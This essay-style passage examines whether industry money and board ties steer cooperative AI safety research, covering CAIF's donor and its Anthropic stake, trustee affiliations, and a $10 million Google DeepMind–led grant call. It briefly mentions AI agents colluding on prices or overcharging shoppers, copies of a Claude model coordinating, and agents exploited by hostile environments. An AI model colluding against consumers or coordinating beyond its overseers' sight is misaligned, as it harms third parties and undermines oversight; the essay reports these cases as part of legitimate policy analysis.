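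CAIF classed all its donations as unrestricted, so the trustees could spend them on any of the charity's aims. A donor that wanted to pick projects would normally have attached conditions. But a sole donor has influence even without conditions, because it can decline to renew. Macroscopic's payments were part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million that already covered 2023, so it should run out by the end of 2026. CAIF's reserves gave it some protection against a refusal. They stood at £2.7 million at the end of 2024, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending.

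### The stake in Anthropic

The same donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The EA Forum's entry on the company lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the participants in its $124 million first funding round, led by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The donor also took part in the next round, the Series B. Anthropic announced the first round in May 2021, the same month CAIF announced its $15 million. Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive and a prospective trustee of CAIF.

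So the original pledge can't have come from profits on Anthropic, which had barely started, but later payments might have. It is unclear whether Macroscopic still owns any shares. The entry on Macroscopic, last updated in April 2026, lists both rounds under "past investments". That could mean Macroscopic has sold its shares, or only that it bought them years ago.

The difference has mattered much more since Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. At that price, 0.001% of Anthropic is worth $17.5 million, more than the entire pledge to CAIF. An early investor that kept even a tiny stake may therefore have most of its wealth in one AI developer. If Macroscopic sold its stake years ago, it has no financial reason to care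 about Anthropic's share price today.

Macroscopic's recent plans fit either possibility. It gave away around $30 million in 2025. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist, it says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments and expects to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead". Gains on Anthropic would explain that expectation, but so would other successful investments or new donors.

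Macroscopic is a nonprofit association, and its registered purpose in Switzerland, as reproduced in OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, rules out any commercial interest. If the shares it holds go up, no owner gets rich, but its staff have more to give away. People who believe their grants do a great deal of good may care about that at least as much as an ordinary shareholder cares about a dividend.

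### Who has sat on the board

Amodei served on CAIF's board, although its first website listed the five board members as "prospective". The 2023 accounts describe the organisation as still led by its "five founding trustees", and company records for the Cooperative AI Foundation show that Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025. Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)* shows no director joining or leaving between the company's creation on 30 June 2021 and the end of 2023. Amodei therefore probably served for about three years and eight months. During that time he ran a company in which the charity's main donor had invested.

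Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, replaced Allan Dafoe as chair of the board on 15 May 2025, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the same day. Donnelly left on 6 June and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined that day, so the donor kept its seat. Thore Graepel, who had recently returned to Google DeepMind, joined in October.

| Date | Trustees who work for developers | Linked to the donor | Others |
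|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Dafoe (Google DeepMind), Amodei (Anthropic), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Donnelly | Hadfield |
| November 2025 | Dafoe and Graepel (Google DeepMind), Horvitz (Microsoft) | Clifton | Hadfield, Tang |
| May 2026 | Dafoe and Graepel (Google DeepMind) | Clifton | Hadfield, Tang |

The last row relies on the charity register's entry for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which no longer listed Horvitz. A copy of the foundation's website from the same month still listed him, but it also had placeholder Latin under the grants heading, so the register is probably more reliable.

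Developers' employees now hold two of the five trustee seats, down from three, which looks like progress towards independence. But if Macroscopic kept its shares, the donor's representative also has a stake in a developer, and people with such a stake still hold a majority. Both of the current employees are from Google DeepMind, whereas the previous three came from rival companies, and each might have objected if another had tried to steer money away from an embarrassing topic.

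The advisers are even closer to industry. Four of the seven on the website work at AI companies: Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes at Google DeepMind, Noam Brown at OpenAI, and Natasha Jaques, who splits her time between Google DeepMind and the University of Washington. The other three, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Kate Larson, are listed with only academic affiliations. The site also lists Akbir Khan, a researcher at Anthropic, as an affiliate. Several of these people may have since changed jobs.

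Fernández Ashman announced in September 2026 that CAIF's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models.

### How CAIF decides on grants

A grantmaking committee, which includes outside advisers, recommends which applications to accept. In 2023 CAIF's executives could approve grants of less than £200,000, and the trustees decided on larger ones. By the 2024 accounts, the limit had fallen to £50,000. If each 2023 recipient had a single grant, the trustees would have decided on three of that year's nine grants under the old limit and eight under the new one. Lowering the limit was an ordinary way to supervise spending more closely, but it also meant that a board with several developers' employees made more of the individual decisions.

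In its 2024 rounds, CAIF received just over 350 applications, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked for revisions to two more. With so few grants, a reviewer's mild preference for one kind of problem could change the whole list, and those who rejected the other applications would rarely have to explain any particular decision in public.

None of the grant money in the charity's 2023 and 2024 accounts went to a developer. Universities received about £2.5 million of the £2.8 million in grants, and Stanford's £393,000 was the largest sum in either year. Some recipients employ people with links to the charity. Carnegie Mellon, where Conitzer works, received £309,000 in 2023, and the University of Washington, where Jaques works, received £410,000 over the two years. The accounts name only the universities for these grants, so the money may have gone to other people there. The field is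 small enough that reviewers will often know the applicants.

One visible safeguard is that trustees received no pay or expenses in either year. CAIF also reported no related-party transactions (dealings with people or organisations connected to the charity). This offers limited reassurance, because the donor's payments don't appear under that heading even though Donnelly had co-founded the donor and was a trustee of the charity.

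The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists a CAIF policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but gives only the policy's title. To assess the funding claim, readers need to know whether a Google DeepMind employee must leave the room when the board considers a study of Google's agents. CAIF could easily settle this by publishing the policy and a record of who stood aside from which decisions.

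### How a tie to a developer could affect a grant

Suppose a university team asks CAIF for £150,000 to test whether Google's and Anthropic's shopping agents push up prices when they interact. The result could embarrass both companies.

If Google were one of CAIF's donors, it could ask the charity to spend the money on something else, or give less next time. Nothing in the accounts suggests that CAIF took such money before 2025. But since June 2026 it has been running a $10 million call for proposals with Google DeepMind and other partners, so this kind of influence is now at least possible.

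An investor's financial interest is less direct. If Macroscopic still had a stake in Anthropic worth $100 million (an invented figure), the study would have to lower Anthropic's value by 0.1%, or about $1.75 billion, to cost Macroscopic $100,000, which is less than the grant itself. An academic paper seldom has an effect of that size, but a law that stopped companies from releasing shopping agents might well have one. An investor's funding is therefore a bigger concern when it goes to groups that campaign for strict regulation than when it goes to most of the work CAIF funds.

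The influence of employees is the most plausible and the hardest to detect. A trustee from Google DeepMind might honestly find the proposal dull because colleagues have already run something similar in private, or might think a harder question about future agents deserves the money more. Neither opinion would look like a conflict of interest in the minutes. Two trustees can't outvote three, but the other three will probably defer to them on technical questions.

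The same knowledge could also save the project, because someone who has seen how companies train their agents can tell the team that its test will be out of date in three months or that it is measuring the wrong thing. Excluding everyone who works for a developer would protect grants from one kind of bias, but it would probably make many of them worse.

CAIF has another reason to stay on good terms with developers, whether or not they fund it. Part of its strategy is to get its ideas into the work of leading AI companies. A charity with that aim may hesitate to fund work that would make those companies stop listening to it.

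### Whether anyone else could do the job

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few other people know the subject. Graepel, for example, co-wrote two of the papers that launched the field and worked on AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). A board without such people might struggle to distinguish deep proposals from fashionable ones.

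This argument is stronger for some seats than for others. Many members of the older multi-agent community have never worked for a developer, and economists led the work on algorithmic collusion. Few people know both this research and how companies train their latest models, but a charity can get the knowledge of training from advisers who have no vote. CAIF already has trustees without a technical background in AI, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, chairs the board.

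A second reply is that these ties haven't stopped CAIF from annoying developers. Its 2025 report on multi-agent risks discussed liability and limits on deployment. CAIF published it ten days before Amodei resigned, when the board still included employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. In 2024 CAIF also took part in drafting the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties. CAIF says later drafts included most of the multi-agent risks it wanted to add. A charity that simply served its trustees' employers is unlikely to have tried to add to the risks they must consider.

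CAIF has also published Anderson's review of recent incidents, which criticizes Anthropic's models. This is fairly strong evidence against crude censorship, because the charity's main donor had invested in Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about grants, because an article about incidents that are already public carries little risk, whereas a large grant for a new investigation could uncover bad news.

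### Safety research and AI wealth

CAIF's position is an early, small example of one that is about to become common. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger puts that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection is conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has now done so.

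Most of this money would presumably go to causes unrelated to AI. But if one dollar in a thousand went to research on how agents interact, that would be $40 million a year, more than 13 times CAIF's income in 2024. Whoever controls that money could soon matter far more to the field than Macroscopic has.

Much of the funding may come from Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Many employees also hold shares, and some of them joined because they care a lot about AI safety.

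Some effective altruists worry about how this will affect the organisations that are supposed to monitor Anthropic. They argue that people who work at the same company hear similar arguments, have similar friends and benefit from the same share price. Such donors will tend to find research that helps companies test and improve their models more convincing than campaigns to make those companies stop. Even if each donor sincerely chooses the best project available, groups that want binding limits on AI development may get very little money. Advice from the movement's own grantmakers may not correct this, since many of them have worked with the donors for years.

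A similar problem arises when a pharmaceutical company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but the institute will find it hard to publish a result that could end its funding. This comparison overstates the conflict of interest for donors who have left Anthropic and sold their shares, and may understate it for donors who still work there.

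Anthropic's employees may also disagree with each other more than this argument assumes. Some are critical of the company's safety policies and could fund its opponents. Someone who has already made a fortune can also afford a fall in the share price, but an institute that needs next year's grant cannot. Governments and older foundations have also begun to fund AI safety work, and if they give enough, no group of donors will have a veto.

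Stan is more pessimistic, writing that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient's giving, invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Someone with a stake in Anthropic had no financial reason to mind the investigation's unflattering account of OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor. The investigation is therefore less reassuring than it is often taken to be. Findings against Anthropic from groups that rely on Anthropic's wealth are a much better test, and Anderson's article is a modest example.

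Grant records will provide another over the next few years. If the worry is justified, organisations that call for binding limits on developers should grow more slowly than the rest of the field, even when their work is good. Slower growth would only be suggestive, since a campaign group can also stay small because it is badly run or few people agree with it. The comparison will be most informative where governments fund similar work. The UK AI Security Institute reported the coordination between copies of Claude Mythos 5, and its funding doesn't depend on the value of anyone's shares.

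## Which problems get funded, published and called safety

The selection claim is that developers' money and framing determine which problems researchers take up and which of those problems people call safety. This could be true even if nobody suppresses results, because researchers could report every result honestly and still never ask the questions that developers would like least. There is little sign of suppression in cooperative AI, since CAIF and several developers have published findings that embarrass AI companies.

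### How money steers research without touching the results

Suppose a computer scientist could study either how shopping agents prove whom they act for or how those agents affect shop workers' wages. A funder offers $300,000 for work on the first topic and nothing for the second. The scientist has two students to pay and applies to study identity. The team publishes whatever its experiments show, and nobody interferes with the findings. Three years later, both students are experts on agent identity and review other people's papers on it. The funder's next call attracts more good proposals about identity than about wages.

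*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a cruder case, in which American cigarette makers set up a research council as part of a publicity campaign that began in 1954. By 1986 the council had given independent scientists more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that work was good, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking is dangerous and preferred projects that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

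Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies now act as a "pseudo-granting body" for research on AI ethics. They checked whether each computer science professor at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received money from any of 14 companies. Their table leaves out professors whose published records contained too little information to tell.

| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial link, including past jobs and student funding |
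|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% for ethics researchers, which attracted attention, is the same as the figure for AI professors in general, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. The 97% comes from only 33 people, and an internship many years ago is enough to count. The survey also measures only contact with company money, not its effects. Measuring those would require comparing professors' topics before and after a grant, or comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out.

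Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove technology companies' intent, because nobody has documents comparable to those that exposed tobacco companies' motives in lawsuits. They think influence doesn't require intent, since applicants adjust their proposals to suit whoever judges them. Williams (2021) reports in *The paper has been very divisive* that academics at one conference rejected Abdalla and Abdalla's paper as "conspiratorial". That seems unfair because the paper disclaims a conspiracy, although Abdalla and Abdalla invited the reaction by choosing the tobacco comparison partly to provoke.

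The comparison is weakest on the questions that matter most to cooperative AI. A cigarette company had no use for good research on whether smoking kills, but an AI developer needs to know whether its agents will attack another company or wreck a customer's business, because it will bear some of the cost. Developers therefore have honest reasons to pay for a good deal of safety research. The selection claim is plausible mainly for research whose findings would cost the developer money and where fixing the problem would mostly benefit other people.

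Shared beliefs can also affect which topics researchers study. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied a community of people who want to make AI safe and who draw on effective altruism and worries about human extinction. They found that online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions helped hold the community together and spread its ideas. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy that hosted a talk on the research, attributes the community's continuing influence to its members' jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

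CAIF's summer school, fellowships and contest would fit that description fairly well. But the study suggests that a community selects the topics, whereas the charge is that developers do. If the community's members choose topics because they sincerely believe in them, removing every developer's donation might change very little. The way an idea spread also doesn't show that it is wrong, since most young fields recruit through friends and prizes.

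The Cooperative AI Foundation's own terms include a mild version of this pressure. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers students $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. Students can apply to extend it each year if their research stays focused on cooperative AI, so one who switched from studying agents to studying wages, for example, would lose the money. This is a normal condition for a specialised charity, and since the fellowship doesn't cover tuition or living costs this year, few students would have to change topic to support themselves.

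### Companies control what researchers can study

Researchers depend on developers for models as well as money. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, sampled 100 random papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used a model someone else had already trained, and companies had made nearly all such models. Only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive had an author from industry, but the industry share was more than three times as high among the models, datasets and earlier results that the sampled papers relied on most.

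Aitken and colleagues stress that this does not prove capture. Nobody can observe what researchers would have studied if companies had not built the models, and using a company's product doesn't mean adopting its priorities. For example, Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to show that it would overcharge shoppers.

Access matters more when the evidence exists only inside a company. METR could not test whether the message board had made OpenAI's agents behave worse, because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly difficult to reproduce or contest work that depends on closed models. Cooperative AI researchers face an extra difficulty, because studying how rival companies' agents treat each other in a real market requires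 records from all of those companies. A simulated prisoner's dilemma needs only a public interface and a small budget. This probably explains part of the field's preference for toy games, without sponsors having to ask for them.

Jobs could have a similar effect, because a student who hopes to work at a developer has a reason to choose topics that developers recruit for. But companies also hire people who have found serious faults in their products. The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf make a broader claim, quoted by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appear to constrain what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. The constraint can't be very tight, because a conference run by two computing societies published *The Grey Hoodie Project*.

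### When developers published nothing on multi-agent safety

Developers' publications would have been an obvious place to present multi-agent research as safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the technical safety papers of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for papers whose titles contained certain safety terms and whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

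Fifty of the papers were about just two subjects, making better use of human feedback in training and working out what happens inside a model. None of the papers was mainly about multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues also asked whether the companies had reasons to do such research, which they might not publish. They thought two of the incentives were weak. When several companies' agents cause harm together, "it might not be obvious who to blame", so a developer risks less damage to its reputation. That uncertainty also makes effective regulation harder to write. But customers would value agents that deal well with other agents.

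They concluded that the topic might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. For two and a half years, the three leading developers rarely labelled work on it as safety. This counts against the charge that developers used the label for work they wanted to do anyway.

The count of zero, however, depends partly on the search method. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which had helped to build Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among agents. Delaney and colleagues mention this work but did not count it, for reasons such as a first author from outside DeepMind or a title without the right keywords. The title "Melting Pot 2.0" doesn't suggest a safety paper, and the team did not describe its work in terms of safety either. With a different search, Delaney and colleagues could have reported a modest programme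 of multi-agent safety at DeepMind and none at the other two companies.

Developers have since published much more under the newer name. Google DeepMind's paper on general intelligence spread across many agents has "safety" in its title, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described failures in groups of their own agents. Google DeepMind has also announced work on "AI Agent Traps", which examines how a hostile environment can exploit an agent. In the same announcement, the company says it spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. That account leaves out Melting Pot and the 2020 agenda, which would both have supported the company's claim to know the subject.

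DeepMind first did multi-agent research without calling it safety, and later called such research safety while leaving out some of its earlier work. Critics could reasonably describe this as a change of label, but the content of the papers changed too. Melting Pot measured whether agents cooperate, whereas the 2025 paper proposes controlled markets and other ways to contain a dangerous network of agents. Public use of agents grew in between, which would have given DeepMind a reason to worry about them regardless of what it called the work.

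### What companies leave out, and what universities leave out too

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper.

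They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation", "hospital", "persuasive" and "hallucinations". Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, and they concluded that companies severely neglect what happens after release. But only 6% of the universities' papers matched. Academics are free to study misleading advice or addictive chatbots but mostly studied other things, so pressure from developers can't be the whole explanation.

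The gap widens when the papers are broken down by risk. Companies published 24 papers on factual errors and coding mistakes, which annoy their paying customers, while universities published 28, despite publishing more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, which mostly hurts other people, companies published 8 papers and universities 53. Without the papers on errors, the shares fall to about 3% for companies and 5% for universities, though one paper can match several topics, so these figures are inexact. We would expect this pattern if the selection claim were true, but keyword searches are crude and the numbers are small.

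Companies' choices also spread through citations. Their 1,527 papers had 119,845 citations, about 78 each, while the universities' 3,578 papers averaged 22. A student looking for an important problem will come across the companies' problems first. Some of this influence is deserved, because companies built the widely used models and could afford experiments that universities couldn't.

The study includes little directly about cooperative AI, and its keyword list has no terms for price-fixing, bargaining or conflict between agents. But Strauss and colleagues warn that the lack of research on safeguards in deployed products becomes more dangerous as agents start to work together. By their reasoning, research on how different companies' agents interact after release would help fill that gap.

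Their preferred remedy is to require companies to provide privacy-protected records of what their systems did. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. For collusion, these records could include pricing agents' written reasons for not undercutting a rival.

### The $10 million call

The best single test of the selection claim is the call for proposals that Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, CAIF, ARIA and Google.org issued in June 2026. Four of the five partners have ties to Google. Google DeepMind is part of the company, and Google.org is its philanthropic arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, co-founded Schmidt Sciences with a fortune made there, and CAIF has two Google DeepMind employees among its trustees. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has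 no obvious tie to the company.

The partners offered up to $10 million in total. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one or two years. The fund could pay for ten projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners promised decisions in autumn 2026. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced any winners.

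Schmidt Sciences runs the operations, but Google DeepMind still has a part in the decisions. Under the guidelines on the Cooperative AI Foundation website, the partners consider the applications, and whichever partner funds a project may attach further limitations if the applicant agrees. Schmidt Sciences normally pays one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress towards the agreed goals. These are ordinary grant terms, but they mean that Google could fund a team testing Google's shopping agents. The guidelines don't name the reviewers or explain what happens when a proposal concerns a partner's own products.

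Outsiders could better judge how much this matters if they knew each partner's share of the $10 million, but the announcement gives only the total. The AI Security Institute, which leads a British fund for alignment research, discloses more. It says that £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI.

A call can also steer applicants through the documents it cites. The partners name three of their own documents as inspiration for this call: Google DeepMind's paper on distributed general intelligence, CAIF's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, and ARIA's plan for its programme "Scaling Trust", which proposes ways for agents to make secure contracts without a middleman. Fit with the agenda is the first selection criterion, so applicants who want to show it will probably borrow ideas from these three. The call also credits earlier work by others.

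ARIA's contribution is evidence against the selection claim. A government agency that doesn't sell agents had already decided that trust between agents deserved a research programme, which is roughly what one would expect if the problem is important and not merely convenient for Google. The evidence is weaker because ARIA also has an interest in promoting the technology. Its programme aims to "unlock" new kinds of coordination between agents, and a government that hopes for economic growth may share the developers' assumption that large numbers of agents are coming and that the task is to make them work.

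### Which areas also help companies sell agents

The partners justify the fund by saying that markets will solve only some of these problems. Economists would call solutions to the rest public goods. For example, a method for spotting dangerous behaviour across many companies' agents might cost $1 million to develop and be worth $300,000 to each of ten developers. The ten would gain $3 million in total, but none would fund it alone, because that developer would lose $700,000 while the other nine benefited for free. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes this argument for charitable funding of basic research on trustworthy AI in general.

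The table applies the question to the four areas in Google DeepMind's announcement. The descriptions of who could gain are inferences.

| Research area | What a company selling agents could gain | What people outside the company could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces | A place to fix faults and sharpen bargaining before release | Early evidence of price-fixing or fraud |
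| The science of agent networks | Fewer breakdowns when customers run many agents | Warning that a group has acquired a dangerous ability |
| Infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment | Customers who trust agents with their money | A way to trace harm to whoever sent the agent |
| Oversight and control of agents in use | Fewer accidents and lawsuits | Limits on agents that harm third parties |

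Infrastructure is the closest to a product. Few people will let an agent spend their savings if it can't tell a real shop from a fake one, so developers and payment companies have a strong reason to work on identity. The partners seem aware of this. Google DeepMind asks for stress tests of the protocols, and Granted AI, a directory of grants, says the call excludes commercial products and projects that only apply standard identity or reputation tools to agents.

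Oversight fits the public-goods argument best. Each developer can watch its own agents, but none can see the whole network, and a company earns nothing by discovering that its rivals' customers are at risk. The other two areas may or may not fit the argument, depending on the project. A simulated marketplace could score agents by the profit they earn or by what shoppers end up paying, and either version would meet the description "realistic test environment". The winning proposals will therefore be much better evidence of whether these areas fit than the headings are.

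Developers have also backed work that customers would be unlikely to buy. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents, alongside studies of cyberattacks and other large-scale harm. One grant is a small sample, but punishing agents that break the rules benefits strangers more than the principal who pays for it.

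### Four problems outside the call

The call's four areas do not include races between developers, legal liability, market power or effects on workers. It is difficult to compare the four areas with CAIF's earlier grants because its accounts often name the university without describing the project. CAIF's other publications and its donor's spending give a partial picture.

Races between developers are the most surprising omission, because the field's favourite model describes them well. Suppose two developers can each spend six more months testing their agents or release them now. Releasing early wins customers from a rival that waits, but if both release early, both are worse off than if both had tested. Rowan's and Celine's agents faced the same dilemma, but here the players are the field's sponsors. A promise to wait if the other waits, and some way to check that it did, would be familiar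 remedies too.

The partners could reply that their call concerns agents rather than companies, and that diplomats and regulators are better placed than computer scientists to slow a race. CAIF's main donor, Macroscopic Ventures, is also helping to fund work on the politics of AI races. It is collaborating on the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a separate call for about $10 million, which is about as large as the call for multi-agent research. *Middle Powers* invites proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, including by helping those two to coordinate.

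The record on liability is more mixed. CAIF's 2025 report discussed who should pay when several systems cause harm together, but the joint call excludes lobbying and research focused on advocating a specific policy or law. A team could study how often agents' records identify the source of the harm, but could not make a case for holding developers liable its main result. American tax law restricts what charities can spend on lobbying, so the rule may exist for legal reasons rather than to protect Google, but it still excludes some of the work that could cost developers most.

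Market power gets little attention. If two or three companies supply the agents that do most of the world's shopping, they could favour some sellers or charge for access to buyers. ARIA's idea of contracts without a middleman might reduce that power, and the call says such infrastructure could preserve "pluralism". But it doesn't address whether so few companies should supply the agents. Effects on workers get no attention, although a company could replace a whole department with the kind of agent team that the field studies.

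These omissions suit companies that sell agents, but they could also have arisen because a group of computer scientists picked problems they know how to solve. Looking at rejected applications could help distinguish the two explanations. The selection claim would have good support if the partners turned down strong technical proposals on, say, how a dominant company's agents treat small sellers, while funding weaker ones on identity. The partners could make this comparison possible by publishing the topics of rejected proposals without naming the applicants.

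### Blaming the network

A related worry is that talk of dangerous networks shifts attention away from the companies that build the agents. Nobody seems to have developed this argument against cooperative AI in particular, but it extends a complaint by Strauss and colleagues that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, when it used to mean measurable errors in a product people use. Describing an accident as "emergent" could similarly make it sound like nobody's fault.

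The wording of the 2026 call gives the worry some basis. The partners acknowledge that most groups of agents today work for a single company or person, yet they ask for research on agents with many different owners. The Hugging Face attack, the best-known accident so far, involved only OpenAI's agents, and both the training and the faulty test were OpenAI's too. A proposal to study that kind of failure would fit the call less well than one about a future marketplace where responsibility is harder to assign. The innocent explanation is that a company can fix its own agents and has good reason to, so charity should pay for research on the harder case, where agents have different owners.

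Research on networks of agents can also make it easier to assign blame, and harder for developers to blame the network. Suppose two developers' pricing agents push a bicycle's price from $147 to $178, and each developer says its agent only followed the other's. An investigator with access to both agents could replay the market, replacing each agent in turn with a simple competitive program. If the price falls only when the first agent is replaced, the first developer has to account for the increase. If replacing either agent brings the price down, the increase depended on both, and both developers have to account for it.

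The charge of rebranding is therefore reasonable when applied to press releases but weaker when applied to the research. CAIF's report recommended liability rules and pre-release tests, both aimed at developers. Projects that trace harm to a particular company would be further evidence against the charge, but projects that only predict how a crowd of anonymous agents behaves would not settle it.

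### When another field already has the problem

Defenders of the field can make a convincing case for this one budget, because other people already study what the field leaves out. Labour economists work on jobs, competition lawyers work on market power, and economists did most of the work on algorithmic collusion long before this call. A $10 million fund can't cover everything, and CAIF has separately welcomed proposals for tools that help humans make decisions together, which the joint call excludes.

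It is less convincing as a defence of the word "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that this view is appealing but conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. A study of shop workers who lose their jobs to agents would be safety research on the simple view, but not in the 2026 call.

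The difference can matter in law. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which included discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems, with a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. The governor later vetoed the bill. A model could have met one standard and failed the other. If lawmakers adopt the call's idea of multi-agent safety, developers may have to test whether their agents can form a dangerous network, but not how those agents affect wages or small shops.
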